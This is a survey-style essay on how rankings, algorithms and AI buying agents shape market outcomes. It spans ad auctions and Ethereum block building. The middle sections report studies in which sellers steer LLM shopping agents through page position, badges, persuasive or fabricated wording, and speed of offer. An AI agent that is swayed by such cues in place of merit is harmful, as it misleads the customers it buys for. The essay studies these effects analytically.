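Suppose a product costs 10 to supply, an advertisement costs 0.30 per click, and one click in ten leads to a sale. Advertising then adds 3 to the cost of each sale, and with a markup of 4 the price is 17. If the sellers' algorithms learn to bid only 0.05 per click, advertising costs 0.50 per sale. The sellers could then raise the markup to 5 and charge 15.50, so they would earn more on each item even though customers would pay less.

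In Zhao and Berman's simulations with Q-learning algorithms, the saving on advertising outweighed the incentive to raise prices when search costs were high. The platform could also benefit, because the extra commission from higher sales exceeded the advertising revenue it lost. Raising the reserve price did not help the platform, because the algorithms coordinated on low bids even more. A higher commission increased its profit and still left customers and sellers better off.

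The researchers then examined more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon, with data on about 2 million products. They estimated search costs from how sales changed as products moved up or down the results. To estimate how many sellers used pricing algorithms, they measured how closely sellers' prices moved together. Prices were lower where search costs were high and many sellers used algorithms, as the model predicts.

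This is weaker evidence than a change in a rule would provide. Markets with high search costs and many algorithms may differ from others in ways that also lower prices, and prices can move together for reasons other than software. The model also uses a first-price auction, while Amazon uses a form of second-price auction. Zhao and Berman do not expect this difference to be crucial, but in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study, Q-learners coordinated on low bids only in first-price auctions. If the same is true of sponsored positions, sellers might save much less on advertising than the model predicts.

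Even so, the result shows that sellers' algorithms can coordinate while prices are below the competitive level. An investigator who looked only at prices would miss that the algorithms had learned to hold down their bids. The result also shows that judging a ranking rule by its effect on one decision is risky when sellers make several.

### Rankings based on past sales

A ranking can also affect prices outside the marketplace. Hotels on a booking site, for example, often sell rooms on their own websites too. Some platforms used to have price parity clauses, which barred sellers from charging less elsewhere. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled Booking.com's clause illegal in 2021. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025) show in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* that a ranking based on past sales can have the same effect without any clause.

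The model has one platform, one seller and two periods. Customers discover the product on the platform but can buy it either there or directly from the seller. The platform sees only its own sales, and it features the seller in the second period if first-period sales were high enough.

Suppose that a product sells for 100 and the platform takes 15 per cent, Amazon's typical commission. Of 100 interested customers, 40 prefer to buy directly from the seller if the price is the same. The seller then earns 60 × 85 + 40 × 100 = 9,100. If it raises the price on its own website enough that all 100 buy on the platform, it earns 8,500. But if the platform features only sellers with at least 90 sales on the platform, the seller gives up 600 now to earn 9,100 in the next period. The platform's commission in the first period rises from 900 to 1,500, because the rule leads the seller to close off its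 direct sales even though the ranking formula doesn't include off-platform prices.

The sales target causes a second problem when the platform does not yet know how popular a product is. A product that appeals to only 80 of the 100 customers misses the target of 90 even if all 80 buy on the platform. The platform then drops it, even though its replacement might appeal to only 70. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia call this promotion inefficiency. The platform accepts it because a strict target pushes more sales onto the platform.

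A ban on using off-platform prices in rankings can therefore backfire. A platform that can see those prices does not need to rely on a distorted sales target, and in the model even an explicit parity clause can improve decisions about which products to feature. This does not settle the case for such clauses, because the main model has no rival platform and so leaves out the common objection that parity clauses protect high commissions from cheaper competitors.

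Under this model, a platform's intentions are also harder to establish. Past sales are a natural measure of what customers like, so a platform could use them without considering prices elsewhere. It could also choose a strict sales target to get sellers to raise those prices. An auditor would need both the ranking formula and data on prices outside the platform to tell these motives apart.

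## How buying agents choose and which sellers win

Marketplaces designed their ranking formulas for human shoppers, who differ in taste, patience and attention. A buying agent reads the same ranked listings for a customer, and many customers' agents may run on the same few language models. If those models all favor the top of the page or a certain phrase, a small advantage in position or wording could win a seller most of the sales.

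### Why similar buyers concentrate sales

Suppose ten sellers offer nearly identical products at the same price, and seller A has a slightly better description. Customers with varied tastes mostly choose for other reasons, so A gets 14.5 per cent of sales and each of the others gets 9.5 per cent. The effective number of sellers is

1/(0.145² + 9 × 0.095²) = 1/0.102 = 9.8.

If every customer uses the same model, and it always picks the product it rates highest, A gets every sale and the effective number is 1. A's advantage is the same as before, but the customers' choices are now perfectly correlated. If half the customers use the model and the rest choose for themselves, A gets 57.25 per cent, each rival gets 4.75 per cent, and the effective number is 2.9.

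When buyers' agents run on several models, sales spread out only if the models favour different sellers. If three models have equal numbers of users, the effective number of sellers is 3 when each model has a different favourite and 1 when they all have the same one. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's, because the leading models have similar designs and are trained on overlapping data. It describes the effect on whole markets as underexplored.

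*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied that effect in a simulated freight market. Every day for 30 days, fifty LLM agents each ranked three of twenty carriers, and each agent's load went to its highest-ranked carrier with enough capacity left. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn loads away. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are all small commercial models.

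For a given set of carriers, all three models had the same favourite on the first day, and it received up to 38 of the 50 requests. The average concentration of GPT agents' first choices that day was equivalent to an even split among about 3.2 of the twenty carriers. Dividing the shippers among the three models had no clear effect on concentration, as the calculation above predicts for models that agree.

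Much of the concentration then disappeared. The favourite could not carry every load, so the rest went to second and third choices. Its price also rose, and agents began to try cheap carriers with few or no ratings. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices had fallen from 79 to 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under random choice. Shippers paid more as the market corrected, with the average price rising from 0.53 to 0.96. This correction might not occur in markets for software or e-books, where sellers never run out of stock.

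The top three carriers' final share also depended on what the platform displayed. With GPT agents, it was 26 to 31 per cent when they saw up to ten carriers at a time and 43 per cent when they saw all twenty, because the favourite then appeared on every list. Claude agents showed no such increase. When the platform displayed each carrier's remaining capacity, the top three's final share fell by about a third and the shippers' surplus doubled. The first day's requests then went to about 9 effective carriers instead of 3.2, so there was little initial crowding.

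### Position, badges and wording

In the freight market, the shared favourite was typically a cheap and reliable carrier. Agents can also favour a product for reasons unrelated to its merits. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, changed prices and ratings slightly, and assigned badges at random, with 500 arrangements for each of eight product categories. Because these changes were random, we can attribute differences in what the models bought to the changes.

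The table shows how often a model would pick a product after one change, if it picked the product 10 per cent of the time before. The top-row figures come from applying the researchers' choice formula to their published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
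| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. Within a row, GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce these preferences. The models also favoured certain positions when they received a plain data list instead of a web page, so an interface designed for agents would not remove the problem by itself.

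Products' market shares also varied by AI model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit in 45 per cent of its fitness-watch purchases, while the other two AI models chose it in about 25 per cent. Some stapler brands made no sales. When the researchers replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the preference for the bottom row switched to the top row. A seller can therefore lose business because an AI company updates its model, even if the product and the marketplace stay the same.

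Sellers can adapt by rewriting their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI seller agent the sales figures for a product and its rivals and asked it to improve the description without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 percentage points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth. They added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of wording each led the model to choose the product at least 95 per cent of the time. The price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. At equal prices, then, even wording worth less than 2 per cent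 of the price could take nearly all the sales from an otherwise identical rival.

However, rivals can copy successful wording. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, had three models choose between one well-known skincare brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented brands. When all ten products had identical specifications, the models recommended the known brand in every one of 670 trials. When one invented brand added claims of clinical evidence, the known brand's share fell to 19.8 per cent. When all nine added such claims, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8 per cent.

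Invented brands that left out the claims while rivals used them got no recommendations, so no brand could gain by being the only one to drop them. Universal use of the claims is therefore an equilibrium, and in it the incumbent regains the market. This equilibrium depends on a rule that lets sellers write their own descriptions without anyone checking them. The claims in the experiment were fabricated, and a marketplace that verified evidence could stop sellers from competing this way.

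### The advantage of the first offer

A buying agent may also negotiate with agents that represent sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studies this in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches a directory, messages some of the businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. The order has value only if it includes every item and amenity (such as outdoor seating) that the customer wanted. The customer's welfare is that value minus the price.

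Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, all from 2024 or 2025. The agents that completed purchases accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepted the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. If a market lets agents pay as soon as one proposal arrives, businesses have more reason to reply faster than to improve their offers.

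The size of the first proposal's advantage is uncertain. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* post reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 93.3 per cent of the time and the third 6.7 per cent, a ratio of 14. For GPT-4.1 in the contractor setting, the ratio was 4.5. The percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each setting. They also compare proposals only by order of arrival, so they do not show how much better a late proposal would have to be to win.

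More search results made customers worse off. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, total welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have contributed to its decline. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' welfare still fell, from 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft.

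Bansal and colleagues suspect that two problems combine. The first is that a longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, so an agent that contacts some of them is more likely to receive a poor proposal first. Because it tends to accept early proposals, it then makes a worse purchase. The second is that the conversations add text that the model has to keep track of. A marketplace that lengthens its list to give customers more choice could therefore leave them with worse purchases.

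No one seems to have published a repeat of the proposal test with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is about the order in which options appear. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between pairs of real New York hotels, and showed each pair in both orders. Five small or weak models picked the first hotel at least 88 per cent of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though order still influenced some of these models. In the freight market, fixing the order of carriers instead of shuffling it had no clear effect on concentration.

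Position bias may therefore be fading in stronger models, but it also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column in Allouah and colleagues' shop but showed almost no preference for the first search result in the Microsoft market, where it could question the businesses before buying. A model that ignores order can still have other strong preferences. On identical tasks in Kireyev's study, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest version valued an extra point of review score almost five times as highly as the largest. If a company moves its users to a cheaper version of a model, different hotels may win their bookings.

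### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same bias

A platform's ranking and sellers' descriptions can exploit the same biases in an AI buyer. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, from January 2026, simulates this with Q-learning algorithms for the platform and six sellers. The platform weights quality and payments in its ranking, awards badges, and can display a decoy, an option that makes another look better. Each seller decides how much to pay for prominence and how manipulative to make its description.

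In the simulation, consumer surplus is the quality of the product bought minus its price. The baseline for comparison is a market where the platform ranks by quality and no seller manipulates.

| Who adapts | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Customers lose more than twice the sum of the two separate effects (27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4 per cent), because the platform sells the positions where manipulative wording works best.

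Surprisingly, customers gain when only sellers adapt. One explanation is that ranking by quality puts the best products where descriptions have the most influence, so those products gain most even if every seller manipulates equally. This is likelier than the paper's explanation, that better sellers earn more per sale and so have more to spend on their descriptions, because the paper's profit formula includes no cost for manipulation. Sellers' adaptation still helped customers when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking score, but harmed them when the ranking depended on payments alone.

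Only some of the inputs come from tests of language models. The position effects draw on several such tests, including one by Allouah and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 4 made 77 per cent of its choices from the top row. The effect of manipulative wording also draws on tests of language models. The effects of badges, "sponsored" labels and decoys are based mainly on studies of people, although other research has found that language models also respond to decoys.

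The rest is assumed. The buyer is a formula with fixed biases, not a language model, and sellers cannot change their prices. The formula also gives quality so little weight that position matters about 8 to 10 times as much as differences in quality and price. Allouah and colleagues' estimates point to a much smaller imbalance. For Claude Sonnet 4, a rating a quarter of a star higher offset the top row's whole advantage, and for the other two models about an eighth of a star or less was enough.

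The size of the result depends on this assumption. When both sides adapt, the loss exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 19.7 percentage points in the main simulation, by 10.6 points in a version that triples the weight on quality, and by 0.7 points when the buyer has no biases. Platforms and sellers can plausibly make each other's manipulation worse, but the 37.1 per cent figure is not a forecast for real shops.

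### An AI that shortlists and an AI that chooses

Some shopping tools recommend a few products and leave the choice to the customer, while others pick one. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares the two types in a model with three products, A, B and C, of high, medium and low quality. Without AI, customers see only the two products that a platform hosts. With AI, they can reach all three, and the AI has exact information about what each customer would pay for quality. An assistant shortlists the two best products for that customer, while an agent selects the best one and asks for approval.

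When people compare two products themselves, they give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs by the larger proportion. This can make even an accurate shortlist harmful. For example, a shopper might value product A at 100, B at 80 and C at 40, but give quality only half its proper weight when price stands out.

1. Without AI, the platform shows A for 48 and C for 19. To the shopper, A seems to offer a gain of 50 − 48 = 2 and C a gain of 20 − 19 = 1. The shopper buys A, and the true gain is 100 − 48 = 52.
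2. With the assistant, the shortlist is A for 46 and B for 35. A now seems to offer a gain of 4 and B a gain of 5. The shopper buys B, and the true gain is 80 − 35 = 45.

The shopper ends up 7 worse off, although A is still on the list and costs less than before. An agent would have picked A at these prices, for a gain of 54. Guo and colleagues find that such losses can happen even when customers as a group benefit from the assistant.

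A shortlist can also soften price competition. The assistant shows B next to A to customers who care a lot about quality, and next to C to everyone else, but B has the same price for both groups. Suppose B sells to 60 customers in the first group at 40, for revenue of 2,400. If cutting the price to 30 would add 15 customers from the second group, revenue would fall to 75 × 30 = 2,250. B's seller therefore keeps the higher price and leaves those customers to C, which also gives A less reason to cut its price. On a platform that hosts A and B, both prices can then be higher than they were without AI, even though customers can now choose from three products.

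An agent that chooses directly can also raise prices on such a platform. Shoppers who underweight quality see A and B as close substitutes, which holds both prices down. The agent gives the difference in quality its full weight, so A's seller can charge more for A's higher quality. These price increases are not collusion, because no seller punishes another for cutting its price.

The platform's interests may differ from its customers'. Guo and colleagues find that no AI design is more profitable for the platform than an agent on a platform that hosts A and B. Yet both the platform's profit and total consumer surplus can be lower under that design than under the platform's best arrangement without AI. These results assume an AI that ranks products perfectly and ignores payments and presentation, an assumption that the agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop did not meet.

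### Can buying agents help newcomers?

An agent can contact businesses that a person would never have time to call. Microsoft argues that agents could therefore reduce information gaps and customers' dependence on particular platforms. In its simulated market, customers whose agents used the best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool returned the three most suitable businesses. In Guo and colleagues' theory, the seller outside the platform sells nothing until an AI can find its product, and then it makes a profit.

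A well-known brand is also less of an advantage when an agent can compare specifications. In Chu and Hou's experiments, an unknown brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher or a price 7.3 per cent lower to win half of its contests against a well-known one. Newcomers also did well in the freight market. In one run, a reliable carrier that started with a poor score from only four reviews carried 81 loads in a month, and its rating rose close to its true reliability.

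Other results point to an advantage for incumbents. Of the 23 models in Kireyev's study that responded to hotels' features, 11 preferred each of the five major chains to an otherwise comparable independent hotel, though only 7 did after controlling for neighbourhood. Most agents in the Microsoft market also did not search widely, although they could. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) adds that recommendations that look good can discourage people from exploring for themselves, which removes one way for a market to correct poor recommendations.

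These differences suggest that agents help a newcomer when it has a visible advantage and they compare it with the incumbent. When products look alike, a familiar name or a prominent position can decide the sale, and the effect grows when many agents make the same choice.

Field data do not yet show which case is more common, because most of the available figures measure the reach of AI shopping tools. Guo and colleagues cite Adobe's finding that visits to US retail websites from generative AI tools rose by 693.4 per cent in the 2025 holiday season, from a modest base. They also report that Amazon's Shop Direct now covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me agent can purchase tens of millions of them. Amazon said 250 million customers have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. None of these figures measures how agents' purchases divide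 among sellers. For that, researchers would need order records that identify both the seller and the model that made or recommended the choice, ideally from before and after a model update.

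## Speed and order of execution in markets run by bots

Buying agents are new, but bots have traded with one another for years on stock exchanges and on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. These markets have explicit rules and detailed records, so researchers can measure outcomes instead of simulating them. Most of the bots are fixed programs rather than AI models, and specialists write them and revise them when they stop making money. Researchers therefore cannot learn from these markets how an LLM agent would interpret a rule, but they can learn where a rule leads after years of competition between automated traders with real money at stake.

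### The race for stale quotes

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, which means they process each order as soon as it arrives. Among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first, even if it arrived only a millionth of a second before the next. This rule dates from trading floors, where people could not exploit such a small lead. The AI buyers in Microsoft's simulated market also favoured the first proposal, although no rule required it.

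*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) argues that this rule creates a wasteful race for speed. In a simplified version of the argument, a share is worth 1,000 pence. A market maker, a firm that always offers both to buy and to sell, buys at 999 and sells at 1,001, earning 1 penny from each investor who trades. Then public news raises the share's value to 1,010. The offer to sell at 1,001 is now a stale quote, and a trader who accepts it gains 9 pence. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer while four other fast firms send orders to accept it. The exchange handles the five messages one at a time. Even if all five firms react equally fast, the market maker's message comes first only one time in five.

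Suppose that 90 investors trade each hour, each paying the market maker 1 penny, and the price jumps ten times. The market maker earns 90 pence and loses 10 × 4/5 × 9 = 72 pence on stale quotes, so it keeps 18. Each of the other four firms makes 10 × 1/5 × 9 = 18 pence, so no firm gains by changing roles. If five more firms join, ten firms split the same 90 pence and make 9 each. Investors still pay 1 penny a trade, because a market maker that charged less would earn more by joining the race against someone else's quotes.

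The firms also spend money on speed. If one of the original five pays 5 pence an hour for a slightly faster connection, it can win all ten races and make 90 − 5 = 85 pence. The others then have to buy the connection too, and all five end up with 13 pence an hour instead of 18. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this competition for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, like the pricing game in the background section. Customers gain in the pricing game when the sellers fail to cooperate, but the extra spending on speed helps neither the firms nor the investors. Real firms have built microwave links between cities and moved their algorithms from software into hardware.

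### Measuring the race

Ordinary exchange data record trades and standing offers but not failed attempts, so they do not show who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses message data from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover the 350 largest UK stocks for nine weeks in autumn 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. A race leaves a clear pattern in these data because some firms succeed in taking or cancelling a quote, while others receive a reply that they were too late.

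Each of the 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races, judged by prices one second later.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and the top three won 55 per cent. These figures imply an effective number of winners of at most 8. The six firms did about 80 per cent of the taking in races but provided only 42 per cent of the quotes taken. As a result, much of the money flowed to them from other traders.

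Race profits were 0.0042 per cent of all trading volume, or £4.20 on every £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in races across the world's stock markets. The London figures are based on direct observation, but the worldwide total is less certain because it extends results from one exchange in 2015 to markets with other rules and firms. Trading became much cheaper overall as computers replaced people, so the races reduced the benefit of automation but did not cancel it.

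### Batch auctions and delays

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then match them all at a single price. The 2013 version of their paper gives one second as an example of the interval, and the version published in 2015 gives a tenth of a second.

Regular auctions would help the market maker in the example in two ways. If the news arrives early in the interval between auctions, the market maker has time to cancel its quote. If it fails to cancel, the other firms have to outbid one another for the share, which pushes the price towards 1,010 pence, so the market maker loses little. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, that applies to one piece of news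 in 10,000.

Batching helps slower traders less when the intervals are very short. *Libra* (2019) calculates a slower trader's chance of beating a single rival if everyone in the same batch has an equal chance. With a delay of d and an interval of L, the slower trader's chance is (L − d)/(2L). A trader who is 1 millisecond slower wins 25 per cent of the time with a 2-millisecond interval, 33 per cent with 3 milliseconds and 49.5 per cent with 100 milliseconds.

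There is little evidence from real exchanges. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions, although some markets had tested related ideas. Several exchanges, including the Investors' Exchange in 2015 and the London Metal Exchange in 2019, proposed "speed bumps", short delays that reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. The estimated saving of 17 per cent was calculated from the London races, not measured in a trial.

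Theory also gives no simple answer on the best interval. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update stale quotes sooner but exposes them to more races. In that model, the faster exchange raises trading costs only if news is frequent compared with ordinary orders.

The race for speed was probably unintended at first, but exchanges now know about it and may have little reason to end it, because they earn money by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that an exchange may design a speed bump to maximise its own profit.

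### Who orders transactions on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs financial programs as well as payments, already divides time into intervals, with one block of transactions added to the ledger in each 12-second slot. But the transactions in a block run one after another, and each can change the price the next one gets. Unlike a batch auction, a block has no single price, so traders still gain by going first, and they compete for their place largely by paying for it.

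For example, suppose a trading pool holds 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 100,000 tokens. The pool sets its prices so that the product of the two balances stays at 10 million. A user who pays 10 ether would normally receive 9,091 tokens. A bot sees the user's order in the public queue and gets its own purchase, also for 10 ether, into the block first. The bot receives the 9,091 tokens, and the user gets only 7,576. The bot then sells its tokens back to the pool for 11.8 ether. Leaving fees aside, the bot makes 1.8 ether, and the user receives a sixth fewer tokens than they would have without the bot.

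Duschang's *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* traces a real sandwich attack against an order that had waited in the queue for 10 seconds. The attacking bot would pay up to 1.8 ether for its place, and whoever orders the transactions can collect that payment. Other bots use ordering to profit from price differences between trading venues, which also keeps prices aligned.

Ethereum's validators, which have each deposited at least 32 ether, take turns adding a block. The validator chosen for a slot is its proposer. If proposers ordered transactions themselves, large operators could afford better software and trading staff, earn more than small ones and gradually crowd them out. Ethereum's developers and researchers proposed proposer-builder separation to prevent this, and it is now in use.

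1. Searchers, who run the trading bots, look for profitable orderings and send them to builders as bundles of transactions.
2. Builders combine these bundles with other transactions into full blocks and bid for the slot.
3. Relays, which both sides have to trust, check the blocks and pass on the highest bid without revealing the block's contents.
4. The proposer commits to the block with the highest bid and collects the money. Only then does the relay release the contents, so the proposer cannot copy the trades.

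A small validator can therefore sell its slot in the same auction as a large one. The software for this, MEV-Boost, is optional, but it handled over 92.5 per cent of blocks in December 2025. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, calculate that validators had received $1.36 billion from block auctions since the start of 2024. Builders kept $404 million, before any refunds to the people who sent them transactions. Most of the value reaches validators, as the designers wanted, but this does not prove that small validators would have disappeared without the separation.

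### The largest builders

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, report that no builder had more than 20 per cent of blocks in late 2022. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7 per cent between them. Öz, Sui and colleagues measured the market between those dates. The table adds shares for the six months to April 2026 from *No Place to Hide* (2026) and a snapshot of about one day from Rated's *PBS Landscape*. Where a source gives only a combined share or an upper limit, the table shows the resulting limit on the effective number.

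| Period | Share of blocks | Effective number of builders |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% | At least 5 |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Top three: 80% | At most 4.7 |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild: 87.7% | At most 2.6 |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | Titan 47.7%, BuilderNet 24.5%, Quasar 15.0% | About 3.2 |
| Snapshot, June 2026 | Titan 50.6%, BuilderNet 29.9%, Quasar 15.5% | 2.7 |

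For June 2026, the calculation is 1/(0.506² + 0.299² + 0.155²) = 2.7, and the remaining builders are too small to change it. The table counts BuilderNet, a group of builders that share transactions, as one builder. Counting its three members separately would raise the figure of 3.2 to about 3.5. The market became more concentrated quickly up to 2024, and its concentration has changed little since, though the leading builders have changed.

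Block counts understate Titan's lead. Rosenmayr and Samadi measure builder surplus, the part of a block's value that the builder does not pay to the validator. Titan earns 80 to 85 per cent of all builder surplus from about half of the blocks. The effective number of builders based on surplus would be 1.3 to 1.6. Builders later refund some of their surplus to searchers and apps, so surplus overstates their profit. Rosenmayr and Samadi write for Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company.

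### Private orders and market share

All builders can see the transactions in the public queue, but many searchers and trading apps send theirs privately to one builder. Suppose the public transactions are worth 1 ether to every builder, and a searcher will pay 0.3 ether for a place in the block. If the searcher sends its bundle to every builder, they can all bid up to 1.3, and competition passes the 0.3 to the validator. If it sends the bundle only to builder A, A can win with a bid just above 1 and split the remaining amount, almost 0.3, with the searcher.

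Now suppose builder B already has private transactions worth 0.5 ether. If the searcher goes to A, A can bid at most 1.3 and loses to B's 1.5, so the searcher's trade does not happen. If the searcher goes to B, the trade goes through. Each private source therefore has a reason to choose the builder that already has the most private orders. The new orders help that builder win more blocks, which makes it more attractive to the next source. Orders sent to a larger builder also have a shorter wait. A builder with half of all blocks wins one every 24 seconds on average, while a builder with 5 per cent wins one every four minutes, by which time many trading opportunities have gone.

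A new builder faces what Öz and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem, because it needs private orders to win blocks and needs to win blocks to get private orders. It can get past this by bidding more than its blocks are worth. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that builders made a loss on 70 to 82 per cent of blocks around September 2025, when Quasar and BuilderNet were trying to gain market share. Titan had also bid at a loss to gain market share before it became dominant.

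The searchers' choice resembles Duverger's psychological effect. Each slot is like a single-seat district, and a builder whose bid falls short by 0.001 ether earns nothing, so searchers desert builders they expect will lose. But unlike a voter with one ballot, a searcher can support several builders at once. The sandwich bot known as jaredfromsubway, the largest payer of priority fees when Rosenmayr and Samadi wrote, sends its bundles to all the major builders.

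To find out how much private orders matter, Zhang and colleagues examined 164,249 streams of transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. For each stream, they compared each builder's share of the payments with that builder's share of all blocks. A stream that pays nearly everything to a builder with few blocks shows a preference for that builder. They classified 75 streams as exclusive, and these supplied 71 per cent of builders' revenue from trading.

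While the market was consolidating in 2023 and 2024, Titan's and Beaverbuild's daily market shares rose and fell with their income from exclusive order streams. After October 2024, this correlation no longer held. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exclusive orders helped the two builders become dominant but that they no longer needed a steady supply of them to stay dominant. The earlier correlation is consistent with feedback between exclusive orders and market share, but it cannot show which caused the other.

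### When a leading builder withdrew

Stronger evidence comes from Beaverbuild's decision in 2025 to close its builder and join BuilderNet. At the time, Beaverbuild and Titan each built about 40 per cent of blocks. BuilderNet was founded to make block building less centralised, and its members share transactions inside secure hardware that keeps the contents private. If order sources had stayed, private orders would have spread across several builders.

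Many of them left instead. The trading app Maestro moved to BuilderNet with Beaverbuild, then switched its preference to Titan around February 2026. Jaredfromsubway ended its exclusive arrangement and began sending bundles to everyone. The trading firm Wintermute, which had run its own builder, began sending its trades to Titan around November 2025 and closed the builder in December. BuilderNet was supposed to reduce concentration, but it had removed Titan's main rival. Titan's surplus rose from 30 per cent of what it paid validators in mid-2025 to more than 80 per cent a year later, compared with about 20 per cent for most other builders.

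Rosenmayr and Samadi argue from these moves that Titan's position is open to challenge, because order sources can leave whenever another builder serves them better. Each source can do so on its own, but most of the moves they describe went towards the largest builder, as expected from the feedback. The moves are therefore weak evidence that a small builder could reverse that feedback.

### Other causes of concentration

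Order sources may also have left BuilderNet because its service was worse. Its secure hardware adds delay, and its members had to run standard software without their own improvements. *Boost+* (2026) also states that BuilderNet has no formal way to reward better block-building methods. BuilderNet would have lost orders because of these weaknesses even without any feedback from market share.

Speed matters here even though slots last 12 seconds. Builders do not know exactly when a proposer will end the auction, so they revise their bids until the last milliseconds. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on the forum of the research company Flashbots, reports that leading builders moved their machines closer to the relays and began bidding much faster. Builders now race to update their bids, much as traders race to reach stale quotes. This favours large builders, which can spread the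 cost of equipment over more blocks.

Exclusive deals alone do not make a builder large. One trading program paid builders 5,715 ether, 97 per cent of it to a builder called "I can haz block?", which stayed small. Zhang and colleagues therefore see exclusive orders as a result of concentration that also speeds it up. They blame the concentration on the separation of block building from block proposing, because it combines economies of scale, unequal information and high entry costs with an auction in which the second-highest bidder earns nothing.

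However, the rule was almost the same in late 2022, when the market had at least five effective builders. It seems to have produced consolidation only after searchers and builders learned to make private deals. Concentration is also not specific to this rule. According to Blockworks Research's *Solana's Block Building Wars*, one company, Jito, had a near-monopoly on block building on Solana, a rival blockchain with a different design, until a competitor called Harmonic appeared in late 2025. Nobody can measure how much of Ethereum's concentration the rule caused, because there is no version of Ethereum without the separation to compare it with.

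Searchers are a useful comparison because some of their strategies need little more than code. *AIDA* (2026) finds that the number of active arbitrage addresses on Ethereum roughly quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. This entry reduced the fifty most active addresses' share of arbitrage trades from about four-fifths to half, but in sandwich attacks the top fifty still made nearly all the trades. Address counts are an imperfect guide, since one searcher can use hundreds of addresses.

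### Changing the protocol

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will build the separation into the protocol itself. Builders will be able to send signed bids directly to proposers, and the protocol will guarantee payment. The main purpose is to end the dependence on relays, which are also concentrated. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five relays handled about 90 per cent of block production in October 2026. Searchers will still be able to make private deals with builders, so the main source of the feedback will remain.

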